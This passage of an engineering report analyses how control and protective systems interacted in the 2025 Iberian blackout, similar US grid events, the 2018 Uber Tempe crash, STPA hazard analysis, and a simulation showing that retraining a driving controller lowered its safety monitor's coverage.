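where cos φ is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, for example, a plant generating 100 MW absorbs about 20 Mvar at any voltage. If its output falls by half, it absorbs only 10 Mvar, and the voltage nearby rises. Most Spanish wind and solar plants ran in this second mode. The US Electric Power Research Institute, EPRI (2025), notes that Spain had long required the capability for voltage control but had not used it.

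Two kinds of protective system were involved on 28 April. Overvoltage protection prevents damage to a plant or transformer by disconnecting it when the measured voltage stays above a threshold for a set time, which can be zero. Automatic load shedding protects the whole grid against a shortage of generation. When a large plant fails, the remaining generators slow down and the frequency falls below 50 hertz (Hz). Relays that respond to frequency, not voltage, then disconnect blocks of customers until supply and demand balance.

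### Oscillations and countermeasures

Around noon, wind and solar made up about 70% of Spanish generation, mostly from the south-west, and Spain was exporting about 5 GW. Bialek counts only ten conventional plants providing dynamic voltage control, few of them in the south. Distant plants help little because reactive power mainly affects voltage near the equipment that produces or absorbs it.

At 12:03, power flows began to oscillate at 0.63 Hz, and the oscillation lasted five minutes. The panel traced it to power-converter controls in southern Spain, according to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an analysis of the final report in the trade magazine POWER. Bialek attributes it to a control malfunction at an unnamed solar plant. A second oscillation, at about 0.2 Hz, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22. It followed a well-known pattern in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe.

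The Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol in response, cutting exports to France and reconnecting transmission lines in Spain. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica, also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. The oscillations died away, but each line now carried less current and so absorbed less reactive power, and fewer reactors were available to make up the difference. Voltages rose, but at 12:32, before any overvoltage cascade had started, they were still below 420 kilovolts (kV) on the 400 kV network, well within Spanish limits.

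In *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, Rouco (2026) estimates how much these measures reduced the amount of generation the grid could lose before its voltage became unstable. He and two colleagues at Comillas, a university in Madrid, simulated the grid as it stood at 12:30 and removed renewable generation from the south-west until the voltage could no longer settle at a stable value. At Carmona, near Seville, the grid could lose 1,268 MW before this happened. With the operator's line and reactor switching reversed, it could lose 2,964 MW.

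Endesa and Iberdrola, two utilities in dispute with Red Eléctrica over the blackout, commissioned this study and supplied much of the data. Its figures also do not show whether the grid would have survived the oscillations without the switching. It is less disputed that the countermeasures raised the voltage, which the panel also found.

### The cascade

From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in under a minute. At a power factor of 0.98, that would have reduced their absorption of reactive power by about 100 Mvar. The panel's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (ENTSO-E, 2026), explains that some plants had no limit on how fast they changed output, so a new setpoint could affect voltage as abruptly as switching a piece of equipment.

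Smaller wind and solar plants lost another 208 MW, for reasons the panel could not establish. Net demand on distribution grids rose by about 317 MW, partly because overvoltage protection disconnected rooftop solar panels. The grid was now short of roughly 1 GW, and no large plant had yet tripped. The larger disconnections followed:

| Time | Place | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Granada | 355 MW of wind, photovoltaic and solar-thermal |
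| 12:33:16 | Badajoz | 727 MW of photovoltaic and solar-thermal |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 928 MW of wind and photovoltaic |

In Granada, overvoltage protection tripped a transformer that connected several plants to the 400 kV grid. The plants had been absorbing reactive power, so their loss raised the voltage elsewhere on the grid. It also reduced the current on the lines. At 12:33:16 the first two losses in the table totaled 1,082 MW, still within the margin Rouco calculated for Carmona. The third brought the total to 2,010 MW, which exceeded that margin.

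A rule of thumb shows why a small loss of reactive power absorption was enough. When a point on the grid loses absorption ΔQ, the voltage there rises by a fraction of about ΔQ/S, where S is the short-circuit power, a measure of how strongly the grid holds its voltage at that point. Losing 355 MW at a power factor of 0.98 removes about 72 Mvar of absorption. If S were 7,000 MVA, the voltage would rise by about 1%, or 4 kV.

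Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV on occasion, while Portugal's limit was 420 kV. Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants were therefore allowed to disconnect as soon as the voltage exceeded Spain's limit, and the others once it was more than 5 kV above it.

Many plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026) reports that some owners had set overvoltage protection below the regulatory limits. Some relays acted without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Enlit, an energy-industry outlet, adds that some relays measured voltage away from the plant's grid connection point. A plant's internal network can be at a higher relative voltage than the transmission line, so its relay may trip while the line is still within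 limits.

The evidence on individual trips is incomplete. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, which covers the panel's 2025 factual report, reports a voltage of 435.4 kV for the first Badajoz trip. The panel warned that the loss of the plant might already have affected this reading. Several owners had no fault records, and the final report does not establish the cause of some disconnections.

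At 12:33:19 the Iberian generators began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. The lines to Morocco disconnected on low frequency, and protection against loss of synchronism opened the alternating-current lines to France at 12:33:21. The last link to France, a direct-current line whose controls held its power transfer constant, disconnected at 12:33:24. Separation probably helped contain the event, since the rest of the European system had no significant disturbance.

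High voltage in Spain was too brief to count as a voltage violation on Europe's incident scale. According to the excerpt from the final report in *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), voltage exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, but a violation must last more than 30.

### Whether load shedding helped

Automatic load shedding began at 12:33:19 as the frequency fell, disconnecting pumps first and then customers on the distribution grids. This reduced the shortage of useful power, as intended. But it also removed customers who had been absorbing reactive power and reduced the current in the lines, and both effects raise voltage. Bialek says that more generators tripped as a result, and Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, also concludes that load shedding raised the voltage.

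Load shedding can't have started the cascade, because more than 2.5 GW of generation had already been lost. It probably couldn't have stopped the cascade either. In the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal lost synchronism even with much more inertia, the energy stored in rotating machines that slows a fall in frequency. Load shedding therefore made the overvoltage worse when the system was already failing, though it's hard to say how much this sped up the collapse.

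The panel found that load shedding had met its requirements. Red Eléctrica (2025) reached the same conclusion for the transmission grid but lacked the data to assess the distribution grids. Load shedding may have high coverage, in the sense used in the tank example, for an ordinary loss of generation, but it had almost none for this event. Testing whether it disconnected the right customers at the right frequency would not have revealed this.

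The table compares the main systems by whether they complied with their own rules.

| System | Met its requirements? | Effect on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed power factor at renewable plants (control) | Generally yes | Absorption fell whenever output fell |
| Voltage control at conventional plants (control) | Some plants did not | Less absorption than the operator expected |
| Shunt reactors, switched by hand (control) | The panel criticised the arrangement, not a breach | 42% of capacity was unconnected at 12:32 |
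| Overvoltage protection at plants (protective) | Many settings did not; some causes are unknown | Each trip raised voltage for the remaining plants |
| Automatic load shedding (protective) | Yes | Reduced the power shortage but raised voltage |

Accounts of the second row differ. Bialek and pv magazine say conventional plants delivered less than 75% of the required reactive power. ENTSO-E's briefing instead describes a rule that output must match the reference at least 75% of the time, which allows long periods of poor response. The rule also did not specify how fast a plant must react, and there was no financial penalty for breaking it.

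### The dispute over responsibility

The panel's briefing states that it had no mandate to assign liability. Spanish authorities and companies have drawn very different conclusions from much the same account of the physical events.

The government puts most of the blame on generators. Joan Groizard, the state secretary for energy, told a parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that the rules for voltage control were clear but companies had to follow them. According to El Periódico's *El Gobierno exime de culpa a la CNMC por el apagón* (2026), he also blamed industry opposition for an almost five-year delay in approving a rule that lets renewable plants control voltage. He conceded that nobody had treated the rule as urgent, because nobody expected poor voltage control to cause a total blackout.

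The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica. Their association, Aelec, argues that Red Eléctrica ignored earlier warnings and ran the system that day with less synchronous generation (conventional plants whose generators rotate in step with the grid) than on any other day of the year, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Rouco's simulations support part of this argument. With the generation schedule of 30 April, which included five gas-fired units in Andalusia, the margin at Carmona would have been 2,758 MW.

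In April 2026, the energy regulator, CNMC, announced penalty proceedings against Red Eléctrica and generating companies. Red Eléctrica maintains that it acted correctly throughout. In its reply, Red Eléctrica (2026) asked for the case to be closed and alleged that the regulator had a conflict of interest. By December, CNMC had calculated the first penalties and was preparing to send them to companies with minor infringements, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026). Three cases, including those against Red Eléctrica's parent company and Iberdrola, concerned alleged very serious infringements.

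These positions are partly compatible. More conventional plants in the south, better performance from those already running, and correct protection settings could each have made the grid safer. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, which supports Aelec's point about margins. But the simulations don't settle whether the operator should have scheduled more plants or could reasonably rely on the ones it had, which depends partly on the parties' legal obligations to one another.

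### Blue Cut and Virginia

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, has investigated two smaller events that had a similar mechanism but did not cause blackouts.

On 16 August 2016, smoke from the Blue Cut fire in southern California caused faults on high-voltage lines. The grid's protection cleared them as intended, but after one fault nearly 1,200 MW of solar generation dropped out. The fault had briefly distorted the voltage wave. From this distorted wave, some inverters, which convert solar panels' direct current to alternating current, calculated that the grid frequency had collapsed and disconnected at once, although the actual frequency was close to normal. Other inverters stopped producing current because the voltage was outside their operating range. This was a control response that could end by itself,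 but it also caused a sudden loss of generation.

In northern Virginia on 10 July 2024, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of demand. A surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line, and automatic equipment repeatedly tried to put the line back into service, which caused six short voltage dips in quick succession. Nearby data centres had power supplies that counted such disturbances. After several within a minute, the data centres switched to backup power and stayed on it until staff reconnected them to the grid. The loss of demand made the voltage rise until operators disconnected capacitors.

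Automatic reclosing is sensible for a line because many faults clear by themselves, and switching to backup after repeated dips is sensible for a data centre. Together, they caused one failed component to lead to the loss of as much demand as a city uses. In all three cases, a setting that protects one unit was harmful when many units used similar settings and responded to the same disturbance. The failures were not independent, even though the units had different owners and shared no hardware.

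### Simulating control and protection together

Engineers can find such interactions with a time-domain simulation, which calculates how the grid changes from one instant to the next. In simplified form, it solves

dx/dt = f(x, V, s)

0 = g(x, V, s)

Here x is the internal state of every generator and controller, V is the set of voltages throughout the grid, and s records which equipment is connected. The first equation describes how machines and controllers respond. The second makes the power flowing into each point equal the power flowing out. The program represents relays as rules. If the voltage at plant i stays above the relay's threshold for longer than the relay's delay, the program changes s to disconnect the plant, then recalculates all the voltages, which may set off another relay.

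Suppose a disturbance raises the grid voltage from 430 kV to 432 kV. Three plants have relays set to trip at 431, 434 and 437 kV, and each trip raises the voltage by 3 kV. The first plant trips and raises the voltage to 435 kV, which trips the second. The voltage then reaches 438 kV, which trips the third and brings it to 441 kV. A model without relays would show a healthy grid at 432 kV. That result would have been correct if all three relays had been set to trip at 435 kV or higher, because none would have tripped.

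Relay delays matter just as much. If a disturbance lasts half a second and the shortest relay delay is one second, nothing trips. An engineer therefore needs the actual settings, which may differ from the grid code's requirements if owners have not followed them. Spain's distribution operators had neither production data nor a reliable list of trip settings for generators below 1 MW, most of which were rooftop solar systems.

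Britain faces a similar problem in planning. Its system operator uses a simplified model to decide how much inertia the grid needs. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, an independent review of that work, warns that the model may overlook local issues affecting protection schemes and small generators.

How detailed a simulation must be depends on the failure being studied. Many grid studies track only the size and phase of the 50 or 60 Hz wave, usually in steps of a few milliseconds. This is enough to simulate a slow rise in voltage and the response of most overvoltage relays. At Blue Cut, however, inverters miscalculated the frequency because the wave was distorted. Predicting this error requires an electromagnetic transient simulation, which calculates the wave in steps of microseconds and includes the inverter's measuring software. These simulations are slow, and manufacturers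 often keep the software secret.

Rouco's margins partly compensate for missing relay settings. His simulation removes plants whether or not their relays would trip, to find how much generation the grid can lose. As in a bounding analysis, the exact settings matter much less if this margin exceeds all the generation that could plausibly disconnect. At 12:30 on 28 April, the margin was far too small to meet that condition.

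### Learned controllers for voltage and power flow

The investigations of the blackout describe conventional controls and manual switching. Researchers are using machine learning to train controllers for the same tasks, and their simulators differ in how much of the protective systems they model.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used test environment for solar inverters. Each learned controller sets the reactive power of one or more inverters. The reward penalises unnecessary use of reactive power and voltages more than 5% above or below nominal. Because the controllers respond to voltage, they are closer to what Spain needed than a fixed power factor.

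The environment contains no protective relays. It calculates a new steady state every three minutes, so the whole Iberian cascade would fit between two decisions. During training, a controller might lose only a little reward for letting the voltage cross a threshold at which a relay would disconnect a real plant. Good results in this environment are therefore evidence about everyday voltage control, but provide very little evidence about how a controller would perform in a cascade.

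A more recent benchmark, *RL2Grid* (2025) by Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, simulates some protective systems. Its controllers manage power flows by reconfiguring substations or changing generators' output, but do not control voltage directly. The simulator automatically disconnects lines that stay overloaded for too long, which shifts their power to other lines and may overload those too. The controllers therefore encounter cascading line trips in training and can learn to prevent them. But the simulator advances in five-minute steps and has no overvoltage relays at generating plants, so it could not reproduce the events of 28 April.

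Adding relays to the training environment would be a clear improvement, but a controller that learns exactly where the simulated relays trip may learn to operate just below those thresholds, because that is often where lines carry the most power or generators waste the least. On 28 April, many real thresholds were lower than the rules implied. Randomly varying the relay settings during training would discourage this behavior. Separate limits on the controller's actions could also keep it well inside the permitted range, but engineers would need to know the real relay settings to choose those limits.

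## The 2018 Tempe crash: emergency braking switched off under automated driving

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. This report includes the crash alongside the plant and grid cases because Uber had disabled a protective function so that a controller with learned components could run. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for 20 months and reconstructed the car's behaviour to within a few tenths of a second.

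The car was a Volvo XC90 with factory-fitted collision-avoidance systems. One warned the driver, and another, automatic emergency braking, applied the brakes if the driver did not respond. Emergency braking does the job of a protective system. Uber had added its own automated driving system, which used laser, radar and camera data to steer, accelerate and brake along mapped routes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) notes that the development of such systems relies on machine learning. An employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

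### The last 5.6 seconds

The driving system first detected Herzberg when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
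| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded those positions and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

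Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, to prevent a false alarm from causing a violent manoeuvre. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but no alert sounded. If braking within the limits could still prevent the collision after the delay, the system braked. If not, it sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually.

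The limits on braking mattered at least as much as the delay. At the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach the deceleration limit of 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained when the software recognised the emergency. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started braking immediately, within both limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39. To stop in time, it would have had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, when the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

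### Why Uber disabled the Volvo's braking

Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons for not running their systems at the same time. The radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misread signals from the other. The Volvo's brake module also had no rule for choosing between brake commands from two sources. Streetsblog (2019) reported a more general public explanation from Uber, which said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that Uber could not at the time build its own system on top of the automatic brakes. Engaging Uber's driving system therefore switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking. Uber relied mainly on the operator, along with its own system's limited braking.

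Volvo later simulated the crash with its systems active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Emergency braking began 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 variations the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system covered pedestrians. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. The NTSB concludes that Volvo's systems "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, which seems about right.

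The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The disabled emergency braking is still relevant because such systems exist largely for drivers who are not looking.

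The operator was not independent of the controller either. People who supervise automation that usually works tend to stop paying attention (automation complacency). A better controller may therefore reduce both the rate of demands λ_k and the operator's coverage c_k. A driving simulation has produced a comparable effect with a software monitor. Uber had worsened the problem in autumn 2017 by reducing the crew of each car from two people to one.

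Uber had solved both technical problems by December 2018. It had changed its radars' frequency and worked with Volvo to settle which system takes priority when both command emergency braking. It also removed the one-second delay, let the system brake to soften an unavoidable crash, and raised the 5 m/s³ limit to 20 m/s³. With the new limit and the old ceiling of 7 m/s², braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to about 23 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

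### Two controllers and one brake

Engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find problems like the conflict over the Volvo's brakes. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat safety as a matter of control. In their view, an accident happens when commands fail to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not any part has broken. A related method, CAST, applies the same idea to past accidents, and the RAC Foundation, a British motoring charity, published a study that used it to analyze the Tempe crash. The analysis below applies STPA to the test car as if the crash had not yet happened, though it draws on hindsight.

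STPA begins with the losses to prevent, which here are death and injury. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the car does not keep a safe distance from people and other vehicles. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the car must keep that distance.

Next, the analyst draws a control structure, a diagram of who or what commands each part of the system and what information comes back. In words, the one for the test car looks like this:

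- Uber's engineers set the driving system's limits and decide when Volvo's emergency braking is active. They receive test data and incident reports.
- The operator can steer, brake, accelerate or disengage the driving system. She sees the road and a tablet, and hears alarms.
- The driving system commands steering, throttle and brakes, using its own sensors. Engaging it switches off Volvo's emergency braking.
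- Volvo's emergency braking, when active, commands the same brakes, using a separate radar and camera.
- The brake module receives commands from both automatic controllers and applies the brakes.

Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers share a process, it may be unclear which is responsible for acting, and each may depend on wrong assumptions about the other.

The third step is to list unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe because it is missing, is given when it does harm, comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or lasts too long or stops too soon. Each entry must include the situation that makes the command unsafe.

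| Type | Driving system | Volvo's emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | Does not brake when a person is moving into the car's path | Does not brake when a collision is imminent and nothing else has braked |
| Harmful | Brakes hard on a clear road with another vehicle close behind | Brakes hard while the driving system is steering around an obstacle |
| Wrong time or order | Brakes too late to stop before reaching a person | Brakes too late to make an impact survivable |
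| Wrong duration | Releases the brakes while a person is still in the way | Keeps the car stopped in traffic after the danger has passed |

According to the handbook, these situations should describe the real state of the world, not the controller's estimate of it. The worked example in *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (2022) shows why this matters. It requires emergency braking to act when an object is approaching and the system "detects an imminent collision". Switched-off equipment detects nothing, so it can never violate that requirement. If the requirement is instead to brake whenever a collision is actually imminent, Uber's configuration fails it as soon as the driving system is engaged.

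### From loss scenarios to requirements

In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. A controller may have a flawed algorithm or an incorrect model of the process. A correct command may fail to take effect, for instance if another controller sends a conflicting one or the actuator follows the wrong priority rule. The analyst derives a requirement from each of these loss scenarios.

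| Loss scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The driving system reclassifies a person, discards her earlier positions and predicts that she will stand still | Keep earlier positions when the classification changes |
| The driving system recognises an unavoidable collision, waits a second and then slows gently | Brake promptly and firmly even when this can only soften the impact |
| Radar interference makes emergency braking miss a person or act for no reason | Use frequencies that do not interfere, and test both systems together |
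| The controllers send different brake commands and the brake module follows the weaker one when the car needs to stop | Define which command takes priority in each situation |
| Engaging the driving system disables emergency braking, and the operator is not watching | Block engagement unless emergency braking, or something at least as capable, is active |

Uber's changes after the crash closely match these requirements. Uber and Volvo already knew about the radar interference and the conflicting commands, so STPA would not have revealed anything new there. They solved these problems by switching one controller off, which created the scenario in the last row. An analyst who updated the control structure after that decision would have had to ask again what happens when no brake command arrives.

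A failure mode and effects analysis, the method behind much of Issue A-47, starts from parts that can break. The test car's driving system reported no sensor or system failures, and the NTSB found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. A careful analyst could still have listed "emergency braking unavailable" as a failure mode, but would naturally have attributed it to a dead sensor or a lost power supply, each with a small failure rate. The actual cause was a setting that disabled emergency braking throughout automated driving, so its coverage was zero.

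Leveson and Thomas claim much more for STPA. They say that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found and many others, at lower cost. Leveson developed the theory behind the method, and the handbook cites presentations at STPA workshops as evidence. Blind trials would be more convincing. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* mentions one that EPRI ran on a high-pressure coolant injection system to test whether several methods could identify an accident.

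### Missing probabilities and the analyst's judgement

Critics object that STPA produces no probabilities, and the one-second delay shows why engineers might want them. Removing the delay makes the car more likely to brake for a person and more likely to brake needlessly. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these to needless braking, but they make Uber's concern about false alarms easier to understand. STPA identifies both dangers but does not show which design would injure fewer people.

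Leveson and Thomas reply that failure probabilities assume failures are random, which errors in software and human decisions are not. Even for hardware, the figures can be badly wrong. One manufacturer calculated that its aircraft battery cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Instead of estimating probabilities, STPA assumes the worst case and lists an unsafe command even when a safeguard exists to catch it.

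This is a good reply when the task is to find hazards, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two designs that both have hazards. A plant that must meet HSE's numerical limits also needs values for λ_k and c_k. STPA can list the kinds of demand k, but the engineer has to estimate the rates by other means.

The results also depend on who does the analysis. Yang, Di and colleagues apply STPA to automated driving and call finding an appropriate control structure a key challenge. The handbook describes its four types of unsafe action as provably complete, but the analyst has to supply the situations that make an action unsafe. Uber trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. An analyst who worked only from the driving system's design could have left out jaywalking, the situation in which Herzberg died.

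Thomas, the handbook's co-author, accepts part of this criticism. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2024) says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient, as with most such techniques. His remedy is a more formal way of writing loss scenarios. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) says it can guide beginners who get stuck and help check a set of scenarios for gaps. That should make two analysts' work easier to compare, though their scenarios will still omit any situation that neither of them thought of.

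### Bypassed trips in plants

Plant operators also bypass trips, often to avoid spurious shutdowns. HSE's rule that sites authorise, record and review every override suits bypasses that somebody decides on individually. Engaging Uber's controller automatically disabled emergency braking, so the bypass took effect on every journey without a fresh decision. A plant could do the same by installing a learned controller whose automatic mode masks a troublesome trip, and a log of manual overrides would not record it. The last requirement in the table would prevent this, because the controller could not start without working protection.

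STPA also makes it harder to treat a bypass as a solution without drawbacks. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* applies the method to a chemical reactor that uses a toxic catalyst and lists two hazards, a toxic release and being unable to produce the chemical. The analyst therefore has to examine needless trips as well as missing ones, and can look for a way to reduce needless trips without causing missing ones.

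The conflict between brake commands has an equivalent in only some plants. The heated tank avoids it because the trip has its own valve. If the trip and the controller shared a valve, their commands could conflict, but always giving the trip priority would solve the problem, since closing the inlet is almost always safe. Hard braking is not always safe, so Uber and Volvo let priority depend on the circumstances. Rancho Seco's feedwater valves were more like the car's brakes, because neither opening nor closing them was always safe.

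Other differences limit the comparison. Volvo's emergency braking was a driver aid, and federal regulators had set no mandatory standard for it, whereas a plant's protective system usually has to meet one. Plant operators often have minutes to intervene rather than a second or two, although 26 minutes were not enough at Rancho Seco. A car can drive on after a needless stop, but a plant must go through start-up again and may lose a day's production, so the temptation to bypass protection is probably stronger in plants.

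The Tempe crash also provides little evidence about learned behaviour. Better-trained recognition software might have identified Herzberg sooner, but engineers chose to discard her earlier positions, build in a one-second delay and disable emergency braking. Those choices would have been just as dangerous in a car without learned software.

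## A simulation in which a better-trained controller weakened its safety monitor

Engineers' decisions explain most of what went wrong at Tempe. Isolating the effect of learning on protection requires retraining a controller while keeping the protective system, the roads and the traffic the same. Terrosi and colleagues did this with a simulated car in 2022. They measured how well an unchanged safety monitor protected the car at five stages of its controller's training. The controller caused far fewer dangerous situations at the last stage than at the second, but the monitored car crashed more often.

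### Driver, monitor and replayed trips

The driver was a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. Terrosi and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city traffic, and saved a copy at five points during training. The monitor used no machine learning. It scanned the road with a laser, compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was closing on an obstacle, and braked hard when the gap became too short. The driver used other sensors, so a check for sensors or software shared with the monitor would have found none.

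Each copy of the driver faced the same 2,400 scenarios. The researchers took 150 starting points in the simulated city and gave each a route through 15 randomly chosen places. They combined every route with four traffic conditions and four random seeds. The default traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the other three conditions doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

The car first drove each trip without the monitor until it crashed or arrived, while the simulator recorded every command. The researchers then replayed the same commands under the same conditions with the monitor running. They logged its alerts but let them trigger the brakes only from two seconds before the recorded crash onward. If the car avoided the crash, they counted a success and ended the run.

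The comparison depends on the delay. Without it, an early false alert could slow the car, which might then never meet the hazard that caused the original crash. In that case, nobody could tell whether the monitor would have coped with that hazard.

Coverage is then a simple ratio:

coverage = crashes the monitor prevented ÷ crashes the driver caused without it

In normal operation, the denominator of this ratio is unknown. When a car brakes by itself or a tank's float switch closes a valve, engineers can rarely be sure that a crash or overflow would otherwise have followed. Testing each event with and without protection shows which interventions were necessary.

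### Results for the five stages

The table gives averages over the four traffic conditions.

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.206 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.174 |

The monitor made every version of the car safer. The fifth driver was the best of the five on its own, but with the monitor, the car was safest with the second driver. A developer who had measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed that it still held at stage 5 would have predicted 0.1066 crashes per km, 39% below the actual average of 0.174.

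The contrast was greatest in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles:

| | Stage 2 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km without monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Coverage | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Crashes per km that the monitor prevented | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Crashes per km with monitor | 0.1725 | 0.204 |

Without the monitor, the fifth driver crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18% more often. The third row, which follows from the first two, shows that all of the driver's improvement was in crashes the monitor already prevented. Crashes the monitor didn't prevent became slightly more common.

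In this simulation, traffic affected coverage much less than training did. When the numbers of pedestrians and vehicles both doubled, the fifth driver's crash rate without the monitor rose from 0.29 to 0.55 per km, but coverage rose only from 0.57 to 0.60. Coverage measured in light traffic was a fairly good estimate for heavy traffic, but a poor one for a different version of the driver.

### Easy and hard demands

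As with the heated tank, a worse mix of demands can outweigh a fall in their number. Suppose that before training a driver creates ten demands over some distance. Eight are easy for the monitor, which has a coverage of 0.95 for them, and two are hard, with a coverage of 0.25. The expected number of accidents is

8 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.75 = 1.9

After training, the driver creates one easy demand and three hard ones:

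1 × 0.05 + 3 × 0.75 = 2.3

Demands fall from ten to four while accidents rise. Average coverage drops from 0.81 to 0.43, although nobody has touched the monitor.

The harm comes from the one additional hard demand, not from the drop in coverage. If training had removed the same seven easy demands and left the two hard ones alone, coverage would still have fallen to 0.48, but accidents would also have fallen, to 1.55. The useful figure is the rate of demands that the protection misses, because an assessor who watches only coverage will object to harmless retraining, and one who watches only the number of demands will approve harmful retraining.

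Terrosi and colleagues explain their results in the same way. They say the driver learned to handle situations in which the monitor used to help, and the situations that remained were harder for the monitor. This explanation fits the totals, but they give no breakdown of crashes by type that would confirm it.

### A checker has no coverage of its own

The idea comes from Popov and Strigini, who in 2010 modelled a main program together with a checker that looks for errors in the program's output. They argue that a checker's simplicity does not make the pair easier to assess, and that measuring a checker on its own may be meaningless.

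Let θ(x) be the probability that the program fails in situation x, and C(x) the probability that the checker catches a failure there. Averaged over the situations that arise in use,

P(undetected failure) = average θ × (1 − average C) − covariance of θ and C

The covariance is positive when the program tends to fail where the checker is strong, and negative when it tends to fail where the checker is weak.

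To see the effect of the covariance term, suppose the invented driver's car meets 100 equally likely situations. Half are easy for the monitor, with coverage of 0.95, and half are hard, with coverage of 0.25, so average C is 0.60. Before training, the driver fails in ten situations, eight of them easy. The first part of the formula gives 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040, and subtracting the covariance of +0.021 gives the true value, 0.019. After training, the driver fails in four situations, three of them hard. The first part is now 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.016, and subtracting the covariance of −0.007 gives 0.023.

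A test team could easily make this mistake by testing the protection on a balanced set of scenarios, averaging the results and multiplying by the controller's failure rate. The resulting estimate would be twice the true value before training and about 30% too low afterwards. Popov and Strigini point out that such an estimate is not a reliable upper or lower limit, because the sign of the covariance is unknown.

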